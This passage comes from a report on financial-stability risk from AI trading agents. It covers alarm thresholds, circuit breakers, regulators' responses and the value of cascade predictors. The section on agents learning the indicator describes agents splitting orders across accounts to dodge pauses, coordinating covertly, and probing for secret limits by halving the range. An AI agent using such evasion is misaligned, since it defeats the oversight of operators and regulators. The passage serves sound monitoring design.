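Suppose a pause costs $10,000 in lost business, a failure costs $1 million, and a timely pause prevents 80 per cent of the loss. The operator should then pause whenever the probability of failure is above 1.25 per cent, so an alarm would be worth having even if it were wrong 98 times out of 100.

The best threshold depends heavily on the cost of the response. In the next example, ten failures occur in 10,000 hours, and the operator can choose among three thresholds. The last three columns give the total cost of pauses and failures in millions of dollars, each for a different cost per pause.

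| Threshold | Failures caught in time | False alarms | $1,000 pause | $10,000 pause | $100,000 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 103.7 |
| Medium | 7 | 200 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 25.1 |
| High | 3 | 20 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| No alarm | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The operator should choose the low threshold and accept a thousand false alarms if each alarm triggers only a cheap pause. But if an alarm triggers a $100,000 shutdown, even the high threshold is barely better than no alarm.

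Lead time matters just as much. Suppose the operator uses the medium threshold, each pause costs $10,000, and a person needs 15 minutes to approve it. If only two of the seven warnings come at least 15 minutes before the cascade, the total cost rises from $6.5 million to $10.5 million, which is more than it would be with no alarm. The operator could automate the pause, or lower the threshold, which might give earlier warnings but would also produce more false ones.

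Nobody knows these numbers for large populations of AI agents. An operator who has seen no failure in 1,000 independent hours can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occur in fewer than about 3 hours in every 1,000. Reid and colleagues call setting such thresholds "non-trivial". They suggest responses that escalate from limiting how fast agents can act to pausing the whole system. This makes sense when probabilities are uncertain, because a first step that causes little disruption can have a low threshold.

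### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker works without an estimate of p or a theory of why a reading crossed its limit. Reid and colleagues propose breakers that cap how often a single agent acts or how much it spends, and others for shared resources. For example, when a team of agents shares a daily budget of paid requests to an outside service, the system could slow them all down if they have used 70 per cent of it by noon.

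The drawback of this simplicity is that some harm has usually happened by the time a breaker acts. That is acceptable if the harm builds up gradually or is reversible, but much worse if the first bad action is a large payment to a stranger or a leak of medical records. A breaker can also fail to act because it measures the wrong thing, as in Wang and Saxena's fake-headline runs, where the exchange pause never started.

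Delays can make both circuit breakers and forecasts more useful. If a marketplace holds every large order for ten minutes, a warning that would have come one minute before an order took effect comes eleven minutes before it instead. Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays for this reason, although the delays also slow legitimate orders.

When agents are spread over many platforms, the bigger obstacle is that nobody has the power to stop them all. One marketplace can pause the agents trading on it, but they may continue to trade elsewhere. Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought operators together to agree on a common halt, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's business.

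An operator could combine forecasts with circuit breakers by using a vulnerability indicator to set the breaker's limit. For example, it could allow a smaller price fall when most agents share a model. A mistaken forecast would then make the breaker somewhat too strict or too loose, but wouldn't switch it off.

### When agents learn the indicator

An indicator that worked on past data may stop working once agents can respond to it. If a platform pauses any agent that sends more than 100 orders a minute, an agent that needs to send 300 can send 75 from each of four accounts. An agent that learns from experience may start doing this without being told to, because pauses hurt its results and smaller batches avoid them.

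Reid and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep the conditions that trigger a breaker hidden from participants. They also warn against training agents to avoid a monitoring signal. If a platform penalises agents for openly discussing prices with competitors, the agents may learn to coordinate in ways that are harder to detect.

Agents may discover a secret limit, though. If the limit is fixed somewhere between 0 and 100, an agent that can test it needs about seven attempts to find it to within one unit, by halving the range each time. Varying the limit at random would make it harder to find but would also make halts less predictable for honest participants, who may reasonably want to know the rules.

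A public warning creates a different problem, because agents that expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can. Suppose each sale already triggers 0.8 further sales on average through its effect on the price. One sale then leads to five in total, including the first. If each sale also raises a published danger reading, and this prompts another 0.1 sales, the total becomes ten. If it prompts another 0.3, the branching ratio reaches 1.1 and the selling can continue without limit, so the indicator would have helped to cause the crash it correctly predicted.

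The size of this effect in AI agents is unknown. An operator could measure it by giving copies of an agent the same market situation, some with the published reading and some without.

Vulnerability indicators are somewhat harder to game, because improving the score often requires changing the population itself. A firm that adds a second model to improve its score may become safer. But it could instead add a slightly altered copy of the first model under another name, which is a reason to measure what agents do instead of counting model names.

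### What authorities and firms have done

The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee that monitors risks to Britain's financial system, told Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding. The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened.

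The Bank of England gave its most detailed public warning on 30 June. In a speech titled *Agents of change*, its deputy governor for financial stability said that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden, 2026). Breeden said the authorities should ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a human approve everything an agent does. Seers (2026) describes the speech as a change of position after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

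Breeden was more cautious about what was already happening, saying that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. Breeden suggested studying market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches but didn't announce any. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. This research is about vulnerability, and Breeden didn't claim that anyone could predict when a crash would happen.

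The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered agents at different institutions that respond to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

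Democrats on the U.S. House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions in June 2026. Wang and Saxena report that the questions concerned "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at registered brokerages. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent-trading accounts by September.

That is a large number, but to judge the danger, an authority would also need to know how much money the accounts hold, how many different models run them, and how much of their trading is in the same shares. If most of the accounts hold small positions in very liquid shares, the risk could be minor. A few thousand accounts run by the same model and holding the same thinly traded share could be much more dangerous.

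Firms are probably not well prepared to stop a faulty model. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software, in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked either a kill switch for AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures.

Payment companies have made more progress on visibility. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets an agent pay with its owner's card. The shop and both banks involved can see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe have launched equivalent services. A card network could therefore count agents' purchases across thousands of shops, and would be one of the few places to observe a population of agents that spans many firms.

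### Is it worth investing in predictors?

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, makes a mathematical case against relying on monitors. If every agent depends on one model, it argues, the risk from a fault in that model doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. Monitoring can't remove this risk, and only limiting the shared dependence beforehand can.

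Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that disables every agent using it. If a thousand agents all use that model, they have a 1 per cent chance each year of all failing together. If they are spread evenly over four such models with independent faults, the chance that all fail in the same year falls to one in 100 million, but the chance that at least a quarter of them fail rises from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

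The assumption that faults are independent is weak. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, and Zhang found near-unanimity among three leading ones. Spreading agents over several suppliers would protect against an outage at one of them, but much less against a headline that all the models misread in the same way.

Nagaraj and Lee's claim about monitoring also depends on their assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent decides on it. From this it follows almost directly that watching the agents can't prevent irreversible harm. The assumption doesn't hold for a bank that delays large transfers for an hour, because a transfer can still be stopped after a warning. Their numerical examples are illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to real data as the central open problem.

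Predictors of when a cascade will occur also have a poor record outside controlled experiments, and a firm that trusts one may delay installing simpler limits. The money for a predictor might be better spent on a second data feed or an automatic spending cap.

Keeping structural limits at their strictest all the time disrupts normal activity. A marketplace that makes every order wait an hour may lose its customers, but it might keep them if it imposed the delay only on dangerous days. Even a mediocre predictor could be worth using if it helped choose those days. Predictors are also more promising for failures that develop over hours or days, such as a false fact spreading among purchasing agents, than for crashes that are over in minutes.

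Much of the cost comes from collecting records that many firms can share, and those records have other uses. Investigators need them to find out which agent started a failure, and firms need them to settle who pays for it. Operators could therefore justify building shared logs even if they doubted that the logs could ever be used to predict a cascade. They could then test predictors on the logs at little extra cost, and give a predictor control over halts only after it had outperformed a simple limit on failures that were not used to develop it.
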